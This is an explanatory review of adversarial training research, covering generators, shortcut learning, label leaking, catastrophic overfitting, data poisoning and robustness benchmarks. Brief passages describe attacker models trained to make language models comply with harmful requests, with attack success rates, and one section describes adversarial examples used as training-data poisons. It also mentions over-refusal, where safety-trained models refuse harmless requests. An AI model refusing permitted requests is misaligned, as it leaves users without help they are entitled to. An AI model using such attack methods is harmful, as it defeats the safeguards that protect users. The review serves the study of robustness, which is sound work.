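# Adversarially generated training data: does it improve robustness or teach shortcuts?

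## What does it mean to train a model on examples made to defeat it?

In adversarial training, a model learns from inputs made to cause its errors, each paired with the correct response. A spam filter learns from messages it failed to catch, and a chatbot from prompts that drew a dangerous answer. The aim is robustness, which *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) defines as the ability to predict correctly on such inputs. A model can have high standard accuracy, meaning it scores well on ordinary unseen data, and still have almost no robustness.

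The *learner* is the model being trained. The *generator* produces or selects the difficult examples, and it can be an algorithm, a person, a search through old data or a second model. The generator finds inputs that the current learner gets wrong, a person or program supplies the right answers, and the learner trains on the result, usually mixed with ordinary data. The process then repeats, because the learner has changed and may now get the old examples right.

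The argument for training a model on examples made to defeat it is that most ordinary data teaches a half-competent model very little. The risk is that the model is trained only on the generator's version of the task and may learn that instead of the task itself.

### Origins

The loop is older than deep learning. Sung and Poggio (1994), in *Example Based Learning for View-Based Human Face Detection*, trained a program to find faces in pictures. It needed examples of non-faces, but any square patch of a picture that isn't a face counts as one, so nobody could collect them all. They started with a small set, trained the detector, ran it on random images, added every patch it mistook for a face to the non-faces, and trained again. They called this a "boot-strap" strategy. It later became known as hard negative mining and stayed in use in object detection for decades.

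In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) moved from finding hard cases to making them. They computed changes to images that were too small for a person to notice but made a network misclassify them, and called the results adversarial examples. They compared the idea to hard negative mining, and added a constantly refreshed pool of these examples to the training data of a small digit-reading network. Its test error was below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with a standard penalty on large weights.

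The search was slow, so Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single fast step. Training on its output cut a network's error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. So the choice of examples mattered, not just the extra variety. But the test attacks came from the same method as the training attacks, a weakness shared by much of the later evidence.

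### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the loop down as one optimisation problem, of a type they trace back to the statistician Abraham Wald:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An input x and its correct answer y come from the data distribution D. The loss L grows as the model's output gets further from y, and S is the set of changes δ that an attacker may make, such as shifting every pixel by at most a small amount ε. The goal is to find the parameters that minimise the expected loss when every input has undergone the worst change in S. The generator performs the inner maximisation and the learner the outer minimisation.

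The formula is appealing because it can cover attacks nobody has thought of yet. If the loss stays small for every change in S, no change in S fools the model, whichever method finds it. This guarantee does not extend to changes outside S, and it holds only if the generator finds the maximum.

The worst change to an input usually can't be computed exactly. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, Goodfellow and colleagues could compute it by moving every pixel the full allowed amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the loss. In a deep network, the loss has many separate peaks around each input. Their one-step attack treats the loss as linear, while projected gradient attacks take several smaller steps and recompute the direction at each one. Mądry and colleagues restarted such an attack from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images, and the runs ended at very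 similar losses. This is decent evidence that the peaks are about equally high, though they grant that a few isolated higher ones could exist. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) still describes the inner problem, finding the worst change, as having no explicit solution.

The expectation creates a second gap because researchers can train a model only on a finite sample from the distribution D, not on all of it. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that researchers have worked hard on finding the worst case near each training example but have neglected regions with no training examples.

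### Five kinds of generator

*Computed perturbations* are the kind the formula describes. An algorithm takes an ordinary input and changes it slightly, using the model's gradients to find changes that raise the loss. Nobody has to label the result, because the algorithm copies the original label, assuming that a small change doesn't alter the correct answer. For language models, the changes often apply to the numerical vectors that represent words, because words themselves can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts.

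*Human authors* can write examples that differ much more from existing data. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues gave paid writers a passage and asked for a sentence that the passage implied, contradicted or left open, and that a model would misclassify. The writers saw the model's prediction after each attempt and had five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other people checked the sentences that had fooled the model, then the team trained a stronger model and repeated the process, for three rounds in all. *Dynabench* (2021) is a platform for running such rounds on several language tasks. Collecting examples this way approximates the inner problem only loosely, because a writer who stops at the first success isn't maximising anything.

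*Mined hard examples* are existing examples that the generator selects. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, computed the model's current loss on roughly 4,000 candidate regions from two images, dropped near-duplicates and trained on the 128 regions with the highest loss. This method comes close to finding the hardest examples in the pool, but it can't find any outside it.

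*Trained attackers* are models that learn to write attacks, and the model trained against them is called the *defender*. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, describe the usual procedure as alternating between training the attacker and training the defender on the attacker's prompts. They instead train both at once, a form of *co-training*, with a judge model comparing pairs of outputs. They also deliberately depart from the min-max formula, because an attacker that won whenever the defender lost could win by making the defender produce gibberish. Their attacker is rewarded for getting the defender to comply with harmful requests and to deflect harmless ones.

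The harmless half of the requests matters because a defender that faces only attacks can do very well by refusing everything. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), in which one model plays both attacker and defender, therefore has the attacker rewrite harmless requests to look suspicious. Refusing harmless requests because they resemble attacks is called *over-refusal*.

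*Proposers of new problems* make up tasks for the learner, which is called the *solver*. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model both invents coding tasks and attempts them. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a setup in which an environment validates each task and supplies the correct solution, and the model earns reward for the quality of its tasks as well as for solving them. The min-max formula no longer fits at all here, because a proposer that maximised the solver's loss would propose impossible problems, and the solver would learn little from them.

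### Three ways the loop can mislead

A model can get every training example right without learning the task. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but guessed at random when the shapes moved, because it had learned location and ignored shape. A *shortcut* is a rule like this one, which gives the right answer on the training and test data but is not the intended solution and fails when the data change.

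A generator can add shortcuts that ordinary data doesn't contain. A *generator artifact* is a regular trace of how the examples were made, which a model can use instead of learning the task. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) describes image classifiers that scored much higher on attacked images than on clean ones after training on a one-step attack. Corrupting a photograph shouldn't make its subject easier to recognise, so the classifiers were presumably using patterns in the corruption to predict the label.

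A *blind spot* is a class of errors that the generator never produces, so training doesn't correct them. A model can have one without having learned a shortcut, and may handle everything it saw in training correctly. Hu and colleagues found that the blind spots of the language model Llama 3 8B changed with the generator used to train it. They first tested a version trained on computed perturbations. Four attacks succeeded on between 0% and 13% of 100 harmful requests, but a fifth, in which a different kind of language model writes prompts likely to lead to a given harmful answer, succeeded on 88%. They also trained a version only on prompts from the fifth method. That method's success rate dropped to 23%, but an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt, which had failed against the first version, succeeded on 88%.

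The last of the three is *label error*, where an example looks hard only because its recorded answer is wrong or ambiguous. Adversarial collection is prone to this because it selects examples where the model and the recorded answer disagree, and either can be wrong. In Nie and colleagues' data, the model disagreed with the writer on 18.54% of examples, but checkers confirmed model errors on only 9.52%. Without the checks, the data would have included the unconfirmed examples, which were around half of the apparent successes. Some of those were surely fine, but a model trained on the rest would learn mistakes.

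### Four tests, and an invented example

Whether training has helped depends a good deal on which test one runs.

A *same-generator test* uses new examples from the generator used in training, so they share its patterns, including any artifacts and any tendency toward wrong labels. A *new-generator test* uses examples from a different generator, or from the old one with superficial features changed. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) made an early comparison of this kind and concluded that a network had overfitted to one algorithm's adversarial examples, since it failed to learn those found by another. The new generator can also be a new person. Nie and colleagues kept some writers' work out of the training data entirely, so that a model couldn't score well on that work just by knowing the writers' style.

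A *retrained-attacker test* uses an attacker optimised afresh against the finished model. A *natural test* uses examples not designed to fool a model.

Suppose a company has an email filter that should block scams, but it misses half of the misspelt ones, half of the fake invoices, and half of those in Portuguese. The company builds a generator that writes misspelt scams and fake invoices, all in English, and trains the filter on them. The filter now misses 5% of each of those two types, but still misses 50% of the Portuguese scams.

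The same-generator test reports 5% errors. A new generator that produces all three types equally often gives the average of 5, 5 and 50, which is 20%. A retrained attacker with one attempt per message soon writes only in Portuguese and gets through half the time, exactly as often as before training. (Given five independent attempts it would get through at least once about 97% of the time. If it could write only English, it would report 5% and miss the problem.)

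The result of the natural test depends on how common each kind of scam is. If misspelt scams make up 4% of ordinary mail, fake invoices 4% and Portuguese scams 2%, and the filter handles everything else correctly, errors fall from 5% of all mail to 1.4%. If the shares are instead 1%, 1% and 8%, errors fall only from 5% to 4.1%.

Now change one detail: every scam from the generator ends with the phrase "awaiting your prompt reply". Take the extreme case, in which the filter learns to block anything with that ending and learns nothing else. Suppose also that real scams never end that way, but that 3% of all mail is honest and does. The tests, with the first mix of mail, then come out like this:

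| Test | Errors before training | After training | After training, with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-generator | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| New-generator (all three types, no phrase) | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Retrained-attacker (one attempt) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Natural | 5% | 1.4% | 8% |

On the same-generator test, the phrase-reading filter, which learned nothing about scams, beats the filter that learned a good deal. The retrained-attacker test doesn't distinguish them, because each filter only partly blocks at least one type of scam. The new-generator test and the natural test do distinguish them. On the natural test, the phrase-reading filter does worse than a filter with no adversarial training, because it still misses every scam it missed before and now also blocks messages from honest people who are waiting for a reply.

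## Can a model beat an attack by recognising how it was made?

Real experiments have produced close counterparts to the hypothetical email filter that blocked one stock phrase. An early one comes from reading comprehension, where a model reads a paragraph and answers a question by copying part of it.

### A distracting last sentence

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, wrote a program called AddSent that adds a misleading sentence to the end of a paragraph. It works in four steps:

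1. It alters the question, replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. A question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution becomes one about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. The list of fake answers is fixed, with one for each of 26 types.
3. About 50 rules join the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, such as "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
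4. Paid workers correct the grammar and throw out sentences that contradict the right answer. If several survive, the program uses the one that produces the model's worst answer.

The added sentence doesn't change the right answer, but it lowered the scores of all sixteen published models that Jia and Liang tested. Their average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Human F1 fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 when the added sentence was chosen at random from those that passed the fourth step.

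Jia and Liang then ran the first three steps on every training question and trained a model called BiDAF on the original and altered paragraphs together. Its score on AddSent, a same-generator test, rose from 34.8 to 70.4, not far below its 75.1 on ordinary questions. For a new-generator test they built AddSentMod, which uses different fake answers and puts the added sentence at the start of the paragraph. The retrained model scored 39.2 on this test, while a model that had never seen an adversarial example scored 34.3. They concluded that the retrained model had probably just learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

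In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) removed both cues. Their version, AddSentDiverse, puts the sentence at a random place in the paragraph and draws the fake answer from all the real answers of the same type in the training data. Adversarial examples made up 20% of the data they trained on. They used a stronger model than BiDAF, so its F1 scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

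| Training data | Ordinary questions | AddSent | Sentence moved to the start | Sentence at a random place | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Position was the more important cue. A model that always saw the sentence at the start in training scored 79.8 when the test put it there and 60.2 when the test put it at the end. With random placement, by contrast, using the fixed list of fake answers in training cost less than 4 points when the test used other answers. (Position can also serve as a cue in defences against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads.)

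All these test sets use distracting sentences built by the same rules, so high scores on them don't show that the model would withstand a different sort of distraction. But there is some evidence that the model learned more than how to spot sentences built this way. Wang and Bansal gave it extra inputs marking synonyms and antonyms between question and paragraph. With ordinary training these hardly helped, raising the AddSent score from 42.5 to 44.6. With AddSentDiverse training the score reached 78.9, and the score on ordinary questions recovered to 84.5. Apparently the model had little reason to distinguish "domestic" from "foreign" until it was trained on adversarial examples.

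### How an attack writes the answer into a picture

AddSent's cues came from choices that its designers could easily have made differently. In images, the cue can come from the formula for the attack itself. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, known as the fast gradient sign method, turns a picture x with correct label y into

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

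The attack moves each pixel in the direction given by the sign of the gradient ∇ₓL. Computing this gradient requires the correct label y.

The simplest case shows where the answer goes. Suppose a linear classifier separates dogs (y = +1) from cats (y = −1) with one weight per pixel, collected in a vector w. For the usual logistic loss, the formula reduces to

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\, y\,\operatorname{sign}(w)$$

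The attack adds the pattern −ε sign(w) to every dog picture and the opposite pattern to every cat picture. Each pattern pushes the classifier's score towards the wrong class. But because every picture with the same label gets the same pattern, a model that could recognise the two patterns could classify the pictures without using the animal.

The linear classifier can't exploit this, because it has to use the same weights for the animal and the pattern. A deep network has many filters, and some can respond to the pattern while others respond to the picture. The patterns made against a deep network vary from picture to picture, but the attack still uses the correct label to compute each one. Training rewards the network for giving that label, so it also rewards learning any regular link between pattern and label.

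*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* named the result *label leaking*. A large image classifier trained on the one-step attack correctly identified 76.6% of clean photographs and 86.2% to 88.7% of attacked ones, depending on ε. The effect was absent when the attack did not use the correct label but pushed each photograph towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. A network trained and tested with this attack scored 77.3% on clean photographs and 72.0% to 73.4% on attacked ones.

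A change computed without the label depends only on the picture and the network, so it can't add any information about the correct answer. If the network mistakes a dog for a wolf, for example, an attack made without the label can't correct the error.

Label leaking also disappeared with multi-step attacks, even though these can use the correct label. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* suggests that their output is more varied and so harder to recognise. Label leaking therefore seems to require an attack that both uses the correct label and changes the input in a predictable way.

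Removing the label leak didn't make the network robust. Against a multi-step version of the least-likely-class attack, with changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, the network trained on the one-step version classified 3.0% of images correctly, compared with 1.8% for a network with no adversarial training. Another fix was to replace the correct label in the attack formula with the network's own prediction. This gave little protection even against one-step attacks, with accuracy of at most 43.2%, compared with 40.7% without adversarial training.

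Leaks can also be too small to notice from overall accuracy. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* re-examined Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier and found 79 test images out of 10,000 that it got right when the attack used the correct label but wrong when it didn't use that label. The attack caused far more errors than that, so accuracy on attacked digits generally stayed below accuracy on clean ones.

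### Catastrophic overfitting

Researchers kept using one-step attacks in training because they need less computation than multi-step attacks, the standard alternative, which repeat the gradient computation several times for every batch of pictures. But training on one-step attacks can fail through what researchers call *catastrophic overfitting*. Partway through training, accuracy against multi-step attacks falls to almost zero, while accuracy against the one-step attack stays high or even rises.

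*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes a run in which accuracy against a ten-step attack collapsed from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, a single pass through the training data. When Pan repeated the run and saved the network every 25 batches, the collapse took about 75 batches. The training loss gave no sign of it.

*Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared a healthy network with a collapsed one on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The healthy network scored 75.2% on clean pictures, 50.0% against the one-step attack and 41.5% against a multi-step attack. The collapsed network scored 75.9% on clean pictures, 99.3% against the one-step attack and 0.1% against the multi-step attack.

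One group of explanations attributes the collapse to the shape of the loss. A one-step attack measures the slope at the original picture and then follows it for the full distance. If the loss bends sharply on the way, the attack may overshoot the point where the loss is highest. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) describes earlier work that traced the collapse to a highly distorted loss surface. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that even before the collapse, the attack lowers the loss on a few pictures instead of raising it. On this view, the attack gradually stops working, and the network ends up training on harmless examples.

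He et al. argue that the attacked pictures help the network because they contain information about the label that the network uses. To test this, they gave each picture a random label, built the one-step attack from that label and checked whether the network predicted it. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time, and a network that hasn't collapsed should score lower because the attack is supposed to push it away from the label. After a collapse, the network predicted the random label on up to about 40% of pictures when each pixel could change by 8 out of 255, and on more than 90% when it could change by 16.

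They also traced this to a single channel in the network's first layer, the one whose output varied most. Removing it cut accuracy against the one-step attack from 99.3% to 13.0% and barely changed accuracy on clean pictures. When they removed the channel and resumed training, the network regained robustness against multi-step attacks, but only for some epochs.

This is strong evidence for label reading. If the attack had just stopped working, accuracy on attacked pictures should have matched the 75.9% on clean ones, but it was 23 points higher. Some caution is still needed, because the network followed the false label only 40% of the time at the usual attack size, so the contents of the picture must still have had a considerable influence. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (2025) adds that, after a collapse, label information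 from certain pictures can carry over to others and make the network much more likely to give them the intended label.

In Pan's experiment, further training didn't repair the damage because the weights had drifted in a direction that makes almost no difference to the training loss. Pan kept a moving average of the network's weights during the run, and the average stayed robust throughout the collapse. Pan then moved in small steps from the averaged weights to the collapsed weights, measuring the training loss and the robustness along the way. The training loss never varied by more than 7.5%, while 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared.

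The drift ends in *gradient masking*, where the gradient no longer points towards the changes that would fool the network, although such changes still exist. An attack that follows the gradient for a step or two then fails, and the network looks robust. During the collapse, the cosine similarity between the directions of the one-step and ten-step attacks fell from 0.82 to 0.00, meaning they ended up at right angles. Accuracy under a weak three-step attack rose to 86% while the ten-step attack was defeating the network. A test that relies on a weak attack can therefore score a collapsed network above a healthy one.

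Pan holds that the training attack does nothing by this stage. He and colleagues reject that view, and their 99.3% result is hard to reconcile with it. The finding about drift doesn't depend on who is right, because a network that infers labels from the attack also has a low training loss, so training doesn't push it back towards robustness either.

### Preventing the collapse

*Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) describes two early remedies. One is to stop training as soon as robustness drops. The other is to add a penalty that keeps the loss close to linear around each picture, so that a single step still finds the right direction, but this can take as long as multi-step training, which removes the reason for using a single step. *SORA* (2026) sorts the many later methods by whether they add random noise before the attack, add a penalty to the loss or adjust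 the size of the attack's step. He et al. argue that a better starting point for the attack isn't enough without a penalty.

Newer methods need less computation. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) adjusts the norm that limits the attack, which alters how the attack spreads its changes over the pixels. This takes 2% longer than plain one-step training. With a noisy start and an extra penalty, it reaches 49.62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks.

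Based on the finding about drift, Pan replaces the current weights with their moving average when robustness on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Pan's training method collapsed in two of four runs without this reset and in none of four with it. With the reset, accuracy against AutoAttack averaged 50.45%. Multi-step training with averaged weights scored 50.49% and took about twice as long. Plain one-step training scored 37.28%, even when Pan kept the best weights from each run.

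Four runs are very few, and Pan calculates that a true collapse rate as high as 53% could still produce this result. The reset is also sensitive to its threshold. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, one run ended at 7.94% instead of 50.61%, because the average had also deteriorated by then. The reset fails altogether for plain one-step training, where the average drifts along with the weights. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes overfitting to the training attack as a frequent problem. Even the best of these methods only brings one-step training up to the level of multi-step training, where half of the attacked pictures still fool the network.

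### What a perturbation contains

Label leaking relies on something like a private code between a network and its attack, but another experiment suggests that perturbations can also contain more ordinary information. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used it to attack every training picture in 250 small steps, changing no pixel value by more than 8 out of 255. They then trained a new network on only the attacked pictures, with their original labels. It reached 99.99% accuracy on those pictures but 6.25% on clean test pictures, where guessing would score 10% and a network trained on clean pictures scored 94.56%. Random noise of the same size lowered test accuracy only to 90.52%.

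Next they changed only the labels. They labelled each attacked picture with the wrong class that the first network had assigned to it after the attack, so a picture of a dog altered to register as a cat was now labelled "cat". These pictures look mislabelled to a person, but a network trained on them scored 78.98% on clean pictures.

So the perturbation contains features of the wrong class, and these must resemble features of real pictures of that class, or they would not help on a clean test. This also explains the 6.25%, because a network trained on cat features labelled "dog" learns to classify cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues checked this by attacking all the pictures in each class towards one chosen class, and a network trained on those pictures confused exactly those pairs of classes. When they removed every original cat picture from the relabelled data, the network could still recognise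 real cats, which it had learned entirely from perturbations on pictures of other things.

Features in the perturbations account for most of the second network's accuracy. The labels could also have passed on information about where the first network draws its boundaries between classes, so a control experiment had that network label pictures of house numbers from an unrelated dataset, SVHN. Training on those gave only 30.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

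Adversarial training also uses attacked pictures with their original labels, but it doesn't ruin a network in the same way because it recomputes the attack as the network changes. If the network starts to treat cat features as a sign of "dog", the next attack on a dog picture can remove them. In a fixed set of attacked pictures, those features stay, and the network only has to fit them. Adversarial training on the poisoned pictures brought clean accuracy back up to 83.01%. But recomputing the attack isn't enough by itself, since the one-step methods do that for every batch and still collapse. The attack also has to be strong and varied enough that the network can't predict it.

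### Detectors that learn one source

A detector of AI-generated images is meant to recognise how a picture was made, but it may learn only the traces of one program rather than those common to generated images. In *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) trained a standard image network to separate real photographs from pictures made by Stable Diffusion 1.4. The network was right 99.3% of the time on that program's pictures, but only 49% to 53% of the time, about chance, on pictures from four other programs.

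Stable Diffusion turns random noise into a picture, and Zhou and colleagues suspected that detectors of AI-generated images were relying on traces of that noise. They adjusted the starting noise until the picture fooled a detector, and added 6,000 such pictures to the training data. The average accuracy of a detector based on CLIP, a large pretrained image model, rose from 79.2% to 94.6% across eight image generators. Some of this gain may come from retraining more of the network, because retraining only the last layer gave 84.1%. But the kind of attack also mattered, because retraining the network in the same way on ordinary pixel attacks gave only 83.5%. Pixel attacks add patterns that no image generator produces, whereas adjusting the noise yields pictures that Stable Diffusion could have made anyway. The improved detector still caught only 34% of the fakes in a varied collection from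 the internet.

A detector can also fail as soon as the image generator is retrained to fool it. Pathak and Dufour (2023), in *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers*, trained detectors on faces from several copies of the image generator StyleGAN2. These detectors caught 99.3% of the faces from copies not used in their training. New copies were then trained with the added goal of fooling one of the detectors, with no loss of picture quality. The first-round detectors caught only 2.8% of the new faces. New detectors trained on those faces caught 99.6% of them but missed almost every face from the first round.

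## What does training against strong image attacks improve?

One-step attacks make poor training data because a network can learn to predict them. Attacks that take many steps from a random starting point are much harder to predict, and training on them gives the clearest evidence that adversarial data can produce real robustness. But that robustness is narrow and involves a tradeoff.

### Projected gradient adversarial training

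Mądry and colleagues established the method, and its core has changed little since. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give typical settings for CIFAR-10, where no pixel may change by more than 8 on the 0–255 scale. Each batch of pictures goes through five steps:

1. Shift every pixel by a random amount within the limit.
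2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the shifted picture, and move every pixel by 2 in whichever direction raises the loss.
3. Bring any pixel that has gone past the limit back to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken ten steps.
5. Adjust the network's weights so that it does better on the result, then throw the attacked picture away.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

$$\delta^{t} = \operatorname{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{t-1},\, y)\big)\Big)$$

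where δᵗ is the change after t steps, α is the step size, and proj, the projection, replaces a change outside the allowed set S with the nearest one inside it. Suppose a pixel starts 3 above its original value and the loss rises with its brightness. It moves to 5, then 7, then 9, and the projection puts it back to 8. If the gradient then changes sign, because other pixels have moved too, it drops to 6. Ten steps of 2 can carry a pixel 20 units, more than the 16 between the two limits, so the random start doesn't restrict where the attack can end.

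All this makes a training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, but it leaves the network fewer stable traces of the attack to learn from. Any attack recomputed for each batch has this advantage over a stored set of attacked pictures, but a one-step attack can't adjust to how the network responds to the finished perturbation. A multi-step attack computes its later gradients on a picture that already contains part of the perturbation, so if the network has begun to use a pattern in that perturbation as a clue to the label, the later steps tend to remove it.

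The test results agree with this argument, which is based on how the attack works. Bartoldson and colleagues found that accuracy under a 40-step gradient attack was only about 1 point higher than under AutoAttack, whose four attacks include some quite unlike the one used in training. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) also tried an attack that uses no gradients. A small network with ten-step training scored 57.4% against it and 49.1% against a strong gradient attack. If training had merely hidden the network's gradients, the score against the gradient-free attack should have been the lower of the two.

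### How robust are the best networks?

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to compare defences. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the top defence on CIFAR-10 in July 2026 was still a network from 2024, which Amini and colleagues made by adding a filter to Bartoldson and colleagues' trained network. The filter measures the average of each internal signal over the training pictures and replaces values close to that average with the average. The theory is that such small variations help an attacker more than they help the network.

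*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer competing method, which adds random noise to each picture and smooths it before passing it to an adversarially trained network.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method (2017) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
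| Leader in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Larger network, more generated images (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| The same network with the filter (2024) | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| Noise and smoothing (2026) | 90.12% | 74.32% |

The results in the last two rows need careful reading because both additions interfere with gradients. Stalder and colleagues' network scored 73.00% against a version of AutoAttack that accounts for the random noise. Amini and colleagues designed an attack around their own filter and ran it on a smaller network, where it cut the filter's benefit from 2.3 points to 2.0. Either way, most of the robustness comes from adversarial training. On a network with ordinary training, the filter left accuracy at practically zero even when pixels could change by only 4.

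Accuracy under attack is lower on harder datasets. Bunzel lists the best network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, at 44.78%. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best network reaches 62.12%, but the attack may change each pixel only half as much.

A network shouldn't be expected to score 100% on these tests, because some attacked pictures no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team look at the 2,629 attacked test pictures that fooled their network. With help from GPT-4's answers, the three judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and that some clearly showed a different one. The attack created these label errors by changing the pictures but keeping the original labels. Without those pictures, the network's score would be 79.49% instead of 73.71%. The team also estimated that people would get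 about 90% of all the attacked pictures right, which is close to the ceiling they predicted for networks from the effects of size and data. Three team members are a small panel, but the examples are convincing, and the team found early signs of the same problem in the attacks used for training. They estimated that reaching human performance by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips.

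### Robust overfitting

Training against strong attacks can cause *robust overfitting*, in which further training keeps raising accuracy on attacked training pictures while accuracy on attacked test pictures falls. The network memorises the training pictures, whereas in the catastrophic overfitting of one-step training it learns the attack.

Amini and colleagues measured the gap between training and test accuracy in a leading network from 2023. It recognised 99.4% of clean training pictures and 93.3% of clean test pictures, a difference of 6 points. Under attack, the figures were 94.7% and 73.5%, a difference of 21 points. Robustness requires more from the data because the network has to be correct throughout a region around each picture, and a network with enough capacity can fit those regions one by one.

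Stopping early helps. Amini and colleagues trained their small network for 200 passes through the data, tested it under attack after each pass, and kept the best version. (They chose it on the test pictures, which flatters the score a little.)

Training on new pictures from an image generator has worked better, since each picture is used only a few times or just once and memorising it helps the network less. Stalder and colleagues trained one network on a million generated pictures, then trained the same design six times as long on 20 million, so that each picture was used less often. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 61.60% to 64.40%, and clean accuracy rose too. The second network had both more pictures and longer training, but training that long on the original million would normally have increased overfitting. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation as the previous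 record-holder to train a network less than a third the size on more pictures, and gained about a point. Another of their networks, trained only on generated pictures, reached 71.7% accuracy under attack.

In the same experiments, however, training on lower-quality generated images led to overfitting sooner, and adding more of them helped less. Even the 2023 network with the 21-point gap had trained on generated images, so they reduce the problem but don't remove it.

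### Other kinds of perturbation

The limit of 8 per pixel is an *L-infinity* limit, which caps the largest change to any single pixel. An *L2* limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. Amini and colleagues' small network, trained only on L-infinity attacks, scored 60.0% against L2 attacks of a standard size. A network of similar design trained on L2 attacks scored 67.7% on the 2020 leaderboard. The two scores come from different training runs, but the comparison suggests that much, but not all, of the protection carries over to L2 attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a larger worst-case gap between norms, averaging 23.5 points over ten models.

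Larger perturbations of the same type also cause errors. As the limit rose from 8 to 12 and then 16, the small network's accuracy fell from 49% to 28% and then 12%. This is expected because the min-max objective covers only the set S used in training. Stalder and colleagues also cite work by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh suggesting that training against one type of perturbation can make a network more vulnerable to another.

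### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robustness usually compare a new network with earlier robust ones, which hides how much accuracy on clean images robust networks lose. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones, and for 90 of them found the ordinary accuracy of exactly the same architecture. The average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 with the L-infinity limit, 4.0 with the L2 limit, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The loss has been shrinking. The average clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 networks rose from 84.6% for those published in 2020 to 91.4% in 2024, but the current leader is still 5.9 points below the best ordinary network, which scores 99.5%.

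Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If all errors are equally harmful and the ordinary network fails on every attacked picture, the leader makes fewer errors overall only when attackers have altered more than about 7% of the pictures. The threshold would be much lower for a bank that loses far more money from a successful attack than from an ordinary error.

### When there is little data

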